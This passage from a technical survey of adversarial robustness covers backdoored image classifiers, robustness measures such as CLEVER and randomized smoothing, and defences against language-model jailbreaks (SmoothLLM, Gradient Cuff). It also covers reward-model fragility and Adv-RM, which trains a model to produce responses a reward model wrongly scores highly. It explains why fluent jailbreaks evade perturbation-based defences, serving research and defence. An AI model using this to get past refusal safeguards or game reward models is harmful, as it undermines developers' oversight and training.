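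A trigger has to work on many different images, so training must make it strong enough for the most difficult one, which makes it stronger than necessary for the others. Suppose the true label leads the attacker's label by 2, 6 and 10 on three images of digits. For the attacker's label to lead by at least 5 on all three, the trigger must shift the lead by 15 in its favour. The attacker's label then leads by 13, 9 and 5, an average of 9, compared with an average of 6 for the true labels before. A small change to the pixels can't easily remove the trigger either. A white square, for example, is still bright after its brightness is reduced by a tenth.

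In this case the training data contained the bad inputs. Digits with the trigger are therefore in-distribution for the poisoned network, and we would expect them to be robust if training moves the decision boundary away from the training data. The result contradicts only the further assumption that robust inputs are safe.

A2D rejects backdoored inputs for being too robust and adversarial examples for not being robust enough, so a defender worried about both attacks will also reject more ordinary inputs. An attacker who can adjust the trigger's strength might aim for the accepted range in between.

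### Robust inputs with the wrong label

Large radii can cause mistakes even if nobody has tampered with the training data. Jacobsen and colleagues call this problem excessive invariance. A classifier has it if it keeps the same label after a change that should alter the label, such as a few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same label, which makes its radius infinite everywhere but its predictions useless.

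One of their examples uses points on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one has radius 1.3. To tell which sphere a point is on, the classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is right on nearly 100% of test points because those 10 coordinates usually contribute very little to the distance.

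An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the coordinates the classifier ignores until the point lies on the outer sphere. This typically takes a change of about 0.7. The classifier's answer stays the same and is now wrong. The coordinates the classifier uses haven't changed, so the radius measured over them is the same for both points, and a detector based on that radius can't distinguish them.

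The ε/2 rule rejects every input whose radius is at most half the budget ε. Its proof assumes that no change within ε alters the correct answer. If a digit has a radius of 0.4 and a change of 0.3 turns it into a different digit, the classifier will keep the old label. The altered digit also has a radius of at least 0.1, since everything within 0.1 of it is within 0.4 of the original.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such changes exist for MNIST digits. For each test digit, their program looked for the training image of a different digit that was closest after small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit towards that image, within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

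They showed the results to 40 people, mixed with unaltered digits, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand-made changes on 26%. At 0.4, they succeeded on 37% and 88%. People's labels for unaltered digits matched the original labels.

The researchers then gave the successful examples to several classifiers. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new labels people gave them. Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces every pixel to black or white.

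| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Changes of up to 0.3 | Changes of up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network made many mistakes too, but the robust classifiers did much worse. The adversarially trained one never matched people's labels on changes within its own budget. The column for 0.3 is based on few images, because most changes of that size did not alter people's labels. Agreement is higher at 0.4, probably because a larger change is more likely to alter the classifier's answer as well.

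Even a correct proof of robustness didn't prevent these errors, because the changes had made many of the original labels wrong. Zhang and co-workers (2019) built a classifier that provably keeps the correct label on 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues gave it all 100 of the program's examples at this limit, including the ones that hadn't changed people's labels. It returned the original label 96% of the time, but matched people's labels only about 60% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

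Training against larger budgets made networks more vulnerable to these changes, and even budgets below 0.1 had some effect. Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset but have little to do with what a digit is. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't remove it. Rotating and shifting the training images made the networks' labels match people's more often, though networks trained against large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

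The problem may be much smaller for photographs at the usual budget. Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 are about ten times larger than the 8/255 typical for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. On ImageNet, a pattern of size 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower curtain, another of its classes. The problem could therefore become more serious as researchers train against larger budgets. No simple norm avoids it, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always fits people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

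### Images made by robust classifiers

The best argument that robust networks have few bad inputs of this kind comes from image synthesis. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarially trained classifiers to create pictures. They started from a blurry random image and repeatedly changed its pixels to increase the network's score for a chosen class. On an ordinary network, this kind of search usually finds changes too faint for a person to notice, but on the robust networks it added recognisable fur, beaks and wheels.

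The search went far beyond the changes used in training. The ImageNet network was trained on changes of up to 3 in ℓ2 distance, while the search could move up to 40 from its starting point. For CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.5 and 30. In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues allowed changes of up to 300 to real photographs, and the results still resembled the target class. The greatest possible distance between two images of that size is about 388.

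*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) supports this finding. It uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. A robust classifier led to better images than an ordinary one.

If the most confident inputs that a search can find for "dog" look like dogs, an attacker who simply maximises confidence will have trouble producing a confident mistake. But for ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues found inputs within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 from noise images that the networks classified with an average confidence of essentially 100%. These inputs did not visibly resemble the training images. Adversarial training therefore seems to make the robustness assumption more accurate for inputs found by a straightforward search. This gives some support to the threshold version of the assumption, in which most bad inputs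 fall below a cut-off.

It is weaker evidence for the empty-region version, because the search follows the gradient from a particular kind of starting image to one high-scoring image and may never come near others. Santurkar and colleagues were trying to make good pictures, and they drew their starting images from a distribution fitted to the chosen class, so these already had roughly the right colours and layout. An attacker could search for high-scoring inputs that look nothing like the class, or add patterns the network doesn't respond to.

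Sehwag and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using noise images. Changes of at most 8/255 were enough to make the network confidently give most of these images the label the attacker chose. Changes that small can't turn noise into a recognisable object, so a robust network can be confident about an image that doesn't resemble the class, although these inputs may have small radii.

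How closely generated images resemble real ones also depends on the measure. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' images scored higher than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards images that a standard classifier labels confidently. They did worse on the Fréchet inception distance from real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The researchers attribute their higher Inception Score to the fact that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to produce confident answers in other networks too.

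The features that a robust network adds may not even belong to the object. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from zebras and to resist ℓ∞ changes, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the search failed to turn zebras into convincing horses. Such a network might very robustly classify a picture of an empty blue sky as a horse.

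## Does measured robustness mean the same thing away from the training data?

When MNIST digits are harder to attack than photographs, the digits may lie farther from the decision boundary, or the attack may search poorly around them. Error in measured robustness can distort a comparison between groups if it varies with something, such as the network's confidence, that also differs between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. An error that was equal on every input would do little harm to the comparison.

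### Two inputs with the same radius

An attack that changes the label gives an upper bound on the radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose inputs A and B both have a true radius of 0.5, and at both the predicted label's score is 2 higher than the next highest score. On the shortest path from A to the boundary, this margin falls steadily by 4 per unit of distance. On the shortest path from B, it falls by only 1 per unit for the first 0.4, then by 16 per unit until the label changes at 0.5.

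An attack like DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the lead, which is 2 at both A and B, by the slope at the starting point. At A the estimate is 2/4 = 0.5, which is correct. At B it is 2/1 = 2, so the attack steps far past the real boundary and stops there because the label has changed. A certificate based on the steepest slope gives 2/4 = 0.5 at A and 2/16 = 0.125 at B.

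| Input | True radius | Attack's upper bound | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 |

If A is familiar and B is unfamiliar, the attack seems to refute the assumption that familiar inputs are more robust, and the certificate seems to confirm it, although the radii are equal. A binary search along the attack's path would correct the upper bound at B, but the lower bound would stay at 0.125 because the slope does reach 16.

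The gap between upper and lower estimates also varies a lot in practice. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, compared CLEVER scores with the size of the changes the C&W attack needed to reach the same labels. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR images, the attack's average change was four to five and a half times the average score. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, it was about one and a half times the score. If the gap differs this much between networks, it might also differ between groups of inputs on one network. In that case, a twofold difference in CLEVER scores, like the one between backdoored and ordinary digits, need not mean a twofold difference in radius.

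### When gradients mislead an attack

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A network's gradients are masked when they are of little use for finding adversarial examples, even though some exist nearby. The attack then fails or needs a larger change than necessary, so the input looks more robust than it is.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide the gradients that attacks use, making a model seem more robust than it is. The defence can include an operation without a usable gradient, such as rounding; add randomness, so that the gradient changes from run to run; or chain together so many calculations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on these effects, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly.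 The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two exceptions.

That is some reassurance about attacks on adversarially trained networks, but the tests used ordinary test images, not unfamiliar ones. Versions of adversarial training that use less compute may also be less safe. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites a finding that training on one-step attacks can produce a network whose loss can't be reliably approximated as linear, and gradient-based attacks depend on that approximation. The paper also treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. If so, one network might mask its gradients more around some inputs than others.

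### Counting confidence instead of distance

An attack that uses the size of the gradients can give misleading results even when the network's gradients are useful. With two labels and a lead of m, the cross-entropy loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) as the lead grows. The rate is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.27 when m is 1, but only 0.00001 when m is 11.5, which corresponds to 99.999% confidence. The gradient with respect to the pixels is this rate times the slope of the lead, so it is close to zero when the network is confident.

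Standard attacks avoid the problem by fixing the size of each step. Under an ℓ∞ budget, they keep only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. Suppose instead that an attack moves by 0.1 times the raw gradient, and that two inputs each lie a distance of 1 from a flat boundary, one with a lead of 11.5 and the other with a lead of 1.

| Input | Distance to boundary | Steps of fixed length 0.1 | Steps of 0.1 times the gradient |
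|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 11.5 | 1 | About 10 | About 7,500 |
| Lead of 1 | 1 | About 10 | About 28 |

The raw-gradient count differs by a factor of more than 250 between inputs with the same radius. Networks are usually more confident about familiar inputs, so this count would tend to make those inputs look more robust than unfamiliar ones even if both had equal radii.

Tramèr and colleagues found this flaw in the detector of Yu and colleagues, which uses the number of attack steps as a substitute for distance. They noticed it because the detector's published evaluation showed an unusually wide gap between attacks that used cross-entropy loss and attacks that used a loss based on the lead. The lead's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten, whereas the cross-entropy gradient can range from 1 for an input classified with low confidence to 0.00001 or less for one classified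 with high confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues then read the code and found that Yu and colleagues had written their own version of projected gradient descent, which neither took the sign of the gradient nor rescaled it. Yu and colleagues used this version both to attack the network and to count steps inside the detector, and said they had left out the sign on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard steps, but they did not test this after an adaptive attack had defeated the original.

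A2D, the detector of Zhao and colleagues, mostly avoids the flaw because its basic iterative method uses the sign of the gradient, and its ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its length. But if the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the attack doesn't move. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between attack cost and robustness, but consider the cost reliable because these attacks make good use of the gradient. This argument depends on how well the gradient around the input guides the attack.

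### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER was designed to measure robustness without depending on a particular attack. It uses random samples to estimate the steepest slope near an input. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound on the size of an adversarial perturbation, so its score can exceed the true minimum, and that gradient masking can inflate this score just as it can inflate robustness measured by attacks.

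His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network. The function rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels, which hardly changes what the network does. But the output is flat between the jumps, so the slope is zero at every randomly chosen point. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives the input the highest possible score, which Weng and colleagues cap at the radius of the ball from which CLEVER draws its points.

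A staircase breaks CLEVER's assumption that the network's output has a finite steepest slope. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with narrow ramps, which satisfy the assumption. Random points will miss the ramps if they are narrow enough, but for images they must be extremely narrow. If CLEVER draws 200,000 points around an image with 3,072 values, it has about 600 million chances to hit a ramp. For it to miss every ramp 94% of the time, the ramps must take up only about one ten-billionth of the staircase. The slope on such a ramp is so steep that a single hit would make the score far too low rather than too high.

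Rounding is the more practical worry. Some networks contain sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, and a computer may round the slope there to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell a robust network from a failed measurement.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER avoids the flat part of the final confidence calculation by using the raw scores. They added that some of its many random points are likely to fall outside a small masked region. For rounding and similar operations, they adopted a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The network runs as usual, but the gradient calculation treats the rounding step as if it left the image unchanged. This requires full access to the network, which they regard as CLEVER's intended setting.

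They tested the technique on 100 ImageNet photographs, excluding those the network misclassified. The table gives the average estimated ℓ2 distance to three other labels, with and without operations that mask gradients.

| Processing before the network | Runner-up label | Random label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Colour values cut from 8 bits to 3 | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
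| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so masking did not inflate them. The reply therefore addresses a masking step that the user knows about, which Goodfellow had already allowed that the user can remove. It doesn't answer his point about silent failures. Raw scores bypass the final confidence calculation, but units deeper in the network can still level off. The result is also still an estimate, which may exceed the true radius.

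This matters for the robustness assumption because much of the direct evidence that adversarial examples are less robust than ordinary digits comes from CLEVER. Each comparison used a single network, so a masking step in front of it would affect both the adversarial examples and the ordinary digits. Levelling off depends on the input, so it could still affect the two groups differently.

### What randomized smoothing certifies

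Randomized smoothing gives a real lower bound, up to a small chance of sampling error. Cohen and colleagues' formula becomes simpler if one assumes the worst about the runner-up, namely that it gets all the probability that the top label does not:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the top label. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If a flat boundary were that far away, 1% of noisy copies would cross it.

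The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may be much more fragile at the same input. Some of the 1% of noise that changes the label could fall in a thin region of another class that starts only 0.01 from the image. The network's own radius would then be 0.01, even though the smoothed classifier's label can't change within 1.16.

The number of samples also limits the size of the certificate. Since p isn't known exactly, one runs the network on n noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p with, say, 99.9% confidence. Even if all n copies get the same label, that bound is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the largest possible certificate is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000.

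The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and constant −5 shows the effect. Smoothing doesn't change its labels, and with unlimited samples the certificate would equal the true radius.

| Point | True radius | Typical certificate from 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| (3, 4) | 4 | 1.91 |
| (30, 40) | 49 | 1.91 |

Certifying a radius of 4 at this noise level would take about 10¹⁶ copies. More noise raises the cap, but the network must then recognise noisier images. The cap does no harm when testing whether an input is robust enough, but it is a problem when looking for unfamiliar inputs that are more robust than the training data, because a far more robust input can get the same certificate as an ordinary one. CLEVER's cap hides these inputs in the same way.

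### Using the lead in place of the radius

For many adversarially trained networks, the robustness radius can be estimated with much less computation. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues asked whether the logit margin, the top label's lead over the runner-up, ranks inputs in the same order as the robustness radius. They call a network margin-consistent if it does.

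A cut-off on the lead can perfectly separate inputs with a radius above ε from the rest, for every choice of ε, exactly when the network is margin-consistent. Without margin consistency, some input has a larger radius but a smaller lead than another. For any ε between their two radii, a cut-off that accepts the more robust input also accepts the less robust one.

No real network meets this condition perfectly, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 32 networks came. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that the lead and the radius put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that the lead orders 87.5% of pairs correctly. They estimated the radius of each of the 10,000 test images with an attack that looks for the smallest image change that alters the label, so the estimates are upper bounds on the true radii. As a check, they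 calculated the share of images that were correctly labelled and had an estimated radius above 8/255. This share differed from robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of about 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

A cut-off on the lead can be set to flag 95% of the images with a radius of at most 8/255. The last column below shows how many robust images that cut-off wrongly flags.

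| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and co-workers | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and co-workers | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |

The lead is therefore a good guide on most of these networks, but high robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be. Xu and co-workers' network, one of the two exceptions, had 63.9% robust accuracy, more than most of the others. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to enlarge the radius directly. For these two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the radius from internal features, using 5,000 training images with measured radii. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

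All of these tests used images from the training distribution, and Ngnawé and colleagues left other distributions and purpose-built inputs to future research. They observed that the adversarial examples from their radius measurements had very small leads. But the attack had placed those examples right beside the boundary, so we can infer little from them about adversarial examples deep inside the wrong region.

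The result may not carry over to unfamiliar images. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the lead indicates robustness because moving an image changes its features by a roughly constant multiple of the distance, at least in directions toward the boundary. Adversarial training encourages this only near the training data. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a lead of 4, but the lead can fall by 20 per unit of distance around the familiar image and by 40 around the unfamiliar one, dividing the lead by these rates gives radii of 0.2 and 0.1. The lead alone would not show this difference. An attacker can also make an image whose features closely match a familiar image's, as Liang and colleagues did with medical scans, so that the two images have almost the same lead.

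Using the lead to test the robustness assumption would also be nearly circular. Networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images, so the leads would probably differ between the groups even if the radii did not.

### What the measurements cost

Computation time limits how many inputs a study can compare. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues measured on one graphics card, calculating CLEVER scores for all 10,000 test images would take about 52 days for MNIST and 133 days for CIFAR-10. They compared only 100 images per group.

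Exact verification is also difficult. The winner of a 2022 verification competition took over 100 seconds on average to check whether a four-layer network with 100,000 neurons was robust at one distance from one image. A binary search needs four such checks, or nearly seven minutes per image, to find a radius between 0 and 16/255 to within one brightness level. Ngnawé and colleagues reported in 2024 that faster methods, which sometimes fail to reach an answer, were still hard to apply to networks as large as the Wide ResNets common on robustness leaderboards.

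Smoothing with 100,000 copies requires running the network 100,000 times per image, while measuring the lead requires one run. Attacking images also takes more computation than measuring the lead, so Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images to choose a cut-off on the lead, then applied it to the whole test set to estimate robust accuracy. For most networks, the estimate was within about two points of the published figure, but for the two exceptions in the table it was off by 11 and 15 points. Using this shortcut on unfamiliar images would require attacking a new sample of them, since the cut-off might not transfer.

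### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs should use the same norm, pixel scale and attack settings for both. It should run several attacks, including at least one that does not use gradients, and keep the smallest successful change to each input. Fixed-length or normalised attacks are safer than attacks that move by the raw gradient.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

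- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They proposed these as checks on a whole defence. To test the robustness assumption, researchers should run them separately on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the overall average could obscure a problem confined to a small group. They should also compare inputs with similar confidence, so that a difference in radius does not just reflect a difference in confidence.

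Finally, proving that familiar inputs are more robust requires lower bounds on their robustness and upper bounds for unfamiliar inputs. On Sehwag and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks within 8/255 succeeded on 44.9% of ImageNet photographs, so at most 55.1% can be robust at that distance. Attacks succeeded on 22.9% of familiar photographs, but a better attack might have succeeded on more. Certifying more than 55.1% of the familiar photographs at 8/255 would prove the gap. That is a demanding standard, since even the network that Altstidl and colleagues trained with generated images in 2023 had a correct and certified label at that distance for only 41.8% of CIFAR-10 test images.

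## Does the assumption hold for language models and reward models?

Language models take text as input, and text has no obvious counterpart to changing every pixel value by 8/255. To compare the robustness of two prompts, researchers must first decide which changes to a prompt count as small and which differences between replies count as a different output.

### What counts as a small change to text?

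Studies of language models mostly use four kinds of change. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit.

| Change | Usual measure of size | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Number or share of characters changed | One letter can reverse the meaning |
| Token substitutions | Number of tokens replaced | Some replacements are much closer in meaning than others |
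| Paraphrases | Similarity score from another model | The score depends on the model that computes it |
| Perturbed activations | Norm of the vector added to the model's internal numbers | The result may not correspond to any real text |

The number of characters changed in a prompt doesn't reliably measure how much its meaning changed. Changing one letter turns "The patient can now eat nuts" into "The patient can not eat nuts", while a paraphrase can replace nearly every character and keep the meaning. Edits are also hard to compare across prompts of different lengths. Changing 10% of the characters takes 2 edits in a 20-character prompt and 200 in a 2,000-character one, and neither the same number nor the same percentage of edits is clearly the fair comparison.

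The kind of perturbation can also affect the result. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of perturbation to small language models and measured the effects on their outputs and internal activity. The pattern of effects differed by perturbation and was only partly consistent across models. One prompt might therefore be more robust than another to typos but less robust to reordered words.

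Replies are also hard to compare, because two replies can have the same content but different wording. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) compares replies segment by segment, since a perturbation may affect only part of a reply. Many studies avoid the problem by reducing the output to a binary outcome, such as whether the model refused a request. The definition of the robustness radius then applies again, although the radius still depends on the chosen distance measure.

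### SmoothLLM

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to provide harmful content it would normally refuse. Some attacks use an automated search to find an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that jailbreaks the model when added to the end of a harmful request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence based on the premise that these suffixes usually stop working when a few of their characters change.

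SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing to text:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Generate a reply to each copy and check whether it contains the harmful content.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies that agree with the result.

Voting makes modest fragility much more useful. If a jailbreak still works on 20% of the altered copies, it works on a majority of ten copies only about 0.6% of the time.

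Without a defence, one suffix attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters in them, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both. The random changes also made ordinary answers less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of common sense about physical objects fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2. SmoothLLM can still prevent jailbreaks despite this loss, because a worse answer to a harmless question is not a jailbreak.

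To calculate how often the vote succeeds, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it works after fewer than k character changes and fails after k or more. Its robustness radius is then k in Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The assumption is much stronger than a statement about the radius, because it also covers every larger change. If two working suffixes of the same length differ in at least k positions, neither is k-unstable. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that the assumption rarely holds in practice and replaces it with a probabilistic one.

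Experiments show that suffixes are fragile, but the limit on the radii of bounded adversarial examples does little to explain why. The prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. With a change that large, the limit would allow an attacked prompt to have a radius of dozens of characters.

### Gradient Cuff

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses a form of score robustness. The score f(x) is the estimated probability that the model answers prompt x instead of refusing. Hu, Chen and Ho observed that this score tends to be lower for malicious prompts than for harmless ones, and to change more steeply around them.

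Gradient Cuff first generates ten replies and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, it converts the prompt's tokens into embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents them, and adds the same small random vector to each. It repeats this with ten random vectors u₁ to u₁₀, generates ten replies each time, and estimates the gradient:

g(x) = the sum over i of [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

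Here μ is 0.02. The detector rejects the prompt if the length of g(x) exceeds a cut-off, which the defender sets using harmless prompts. The whole procedure takes up to 110 replies per prompt.

Hu and colleagues tested it on harmful requests altered by six kinds of jailbreak attack. The table shows how often each version rejected these requests and how often it rejected harmless prompts.

| Version | Llama 2: jailbreaks, harmless | Vicuna: jailbreaks, harmless |
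|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8%, 1.2% | 29.6%, 0.8% |
| Both steps | 88.3%, 2.2% | 74.3%, 3.4% |

The second step added a lot, especially on Vicuna. But it may partly detect inconsistent replies instead of a steep score. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and the added vector has no effect. The estimated refusal rates from two sets of ten replies will still typically differ by about 0.2, and dividing by 0.02 gives an apparent slope of about 10. A prompt the model never refuses gives a slope of 0. Inconsistent refusals may be a good sign of a jailbreak, but they don't show that the prompt is close to a boundary. Hu and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the smoothness of the score, that using more replies and more random vectors reduces this error.

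Hu and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, which stopped 76.3% of the jailbreaks on Llama 2 and 41.3% on Vicuna. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Llama 2 scored 27.1% with SmoothLLM and 37.8% with Gradient Cuff, while Vicuna scored 30.3% and 46.2%. Hu and colleagues designed Gradient Cuff, and their evaluation includes several attacks that don't use suffixes. When each defence's designers tested it against attacks adapted to it, SmoothLLM remained effective and Gradient Cuff mostly did, though its detection rate fell by about half in the worst case.

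### Why fluent requests need not be fragile

An optimised suffix often means nothing to a human reader. The search chooses its characters for their exact combined effect on one model, so changing a few can destroy that effect, and the model cannot recover the original from context. A fluent jailbreak, such as a harmful request presented as part of a story, relies on its meaning, which survives a few typos just as the meaning of an ordinary question does.

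The results partly fit this explanation. SmoothLLM roughly halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that produces fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it 29-fold on GPT-3.5. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff rejected 89% of prompts with optimised suffixes, compared with 69% of those from PAIR and 57% from TAP, which also produces fluent prompts. On Llama 2, the corresponding rates were 99%, 77% and 95%. Fluent jailbreaks can therefore be fragile on some models, perhaps because those models already come close to refusing them.

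The type of perturbation also matters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) gives an example in which a model refused a role-play request after random character replacements but answered it after random insertions.

A vote can even help an attack that survives most perturbations. If a jailbreak works on 70% of altered copies, it succeeds in a majority vote among ten copies about 85% of the time. A low robustness radius is therefore good evidence of one style of attack, but prompts with a high radius can still be unsafe.

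### Reward models and rewritten answers

A reward model gives a numerical score to another model's response. Developers use these scores to train language models, so if a reward model scores bad responses above good ones, a language model can learn to produce the bad ones.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether small changes alter these preferences. They applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The changes should leave the better response better, and they measured how often each reward model still preferred it. Random guessing would give 50%.

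The table shows accuracy before and after some of these changes for three reward models. The lookalike letters come from other alphabets.

| Change | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 79% → 77% |
| Random letters substituted in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% | 83% → 64% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
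| Lookalike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |

The format of the answers explains the maths result. In RewardBench, every correct maths answer appears in a box and every wrong one follows a heading that reads "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of the smaller Skywork model fell from above 95% to 73%, so it had probably relied partly on the format. InternLM2's accuracy hardly changed, so not all reward models have this weakness.

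These results show that ordinary benchmark inputs can be fragile, even for models that score well on them. However, accuracy doesn't measure how many individual preferences change. If 10 out of 100 preferences change from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes to the inputs greatly altered the scores but had little effect on accuracy. Because they applied fixed changes instead of searching for the most harmful one, their results probably understate how fragile the preferences are.

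Training on paraphrases helps. For a prompt x, a response y with a human rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ of that response, Wu and colleagues minimise

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where R is the reward model's score and α, usually 10, sets the importance of giving both versions the same score. The next table compares this method with ordinary training.

| Type of prompt | Original accuracy: ordinary, paraphrase-trained | Accuracy after changes: ordinary, paraphrase-trained |
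|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% |
| Coding and maths | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% |

As with adversarial training for images, the gain in robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. On safety prompts, accuracy on altered inputs fell too, so the gap shrank only because accuracy on unaltered inputs fell more. On chat prompts, the average loss from changes other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points, so training on one kind of change can protect against others. The method also improved the responses chosen with the reward model's help, which an automated judge preferred to those chosen with an ordinarily trained model in up to 59% of cases.

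### High scores far from the training data

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for bad responses that reward models score highly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model rates highly and a second rates poorly. They treat strong disagreement between the two reward models as a sign that a response is out-of-distribution and probably bad.

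They compared Adv-RM with TextFooler, which replaces individual words with synonyms. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the attack's response higher than one that human judges considered better.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 13% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

Some successful responses just repeated the prompt, contained gibberish in the middle of a long text, or had no punctuation. However, the success rates depend on the judge. For Llama-Nemotron, the rate was 71% with one language model as the judge and 24% with another.

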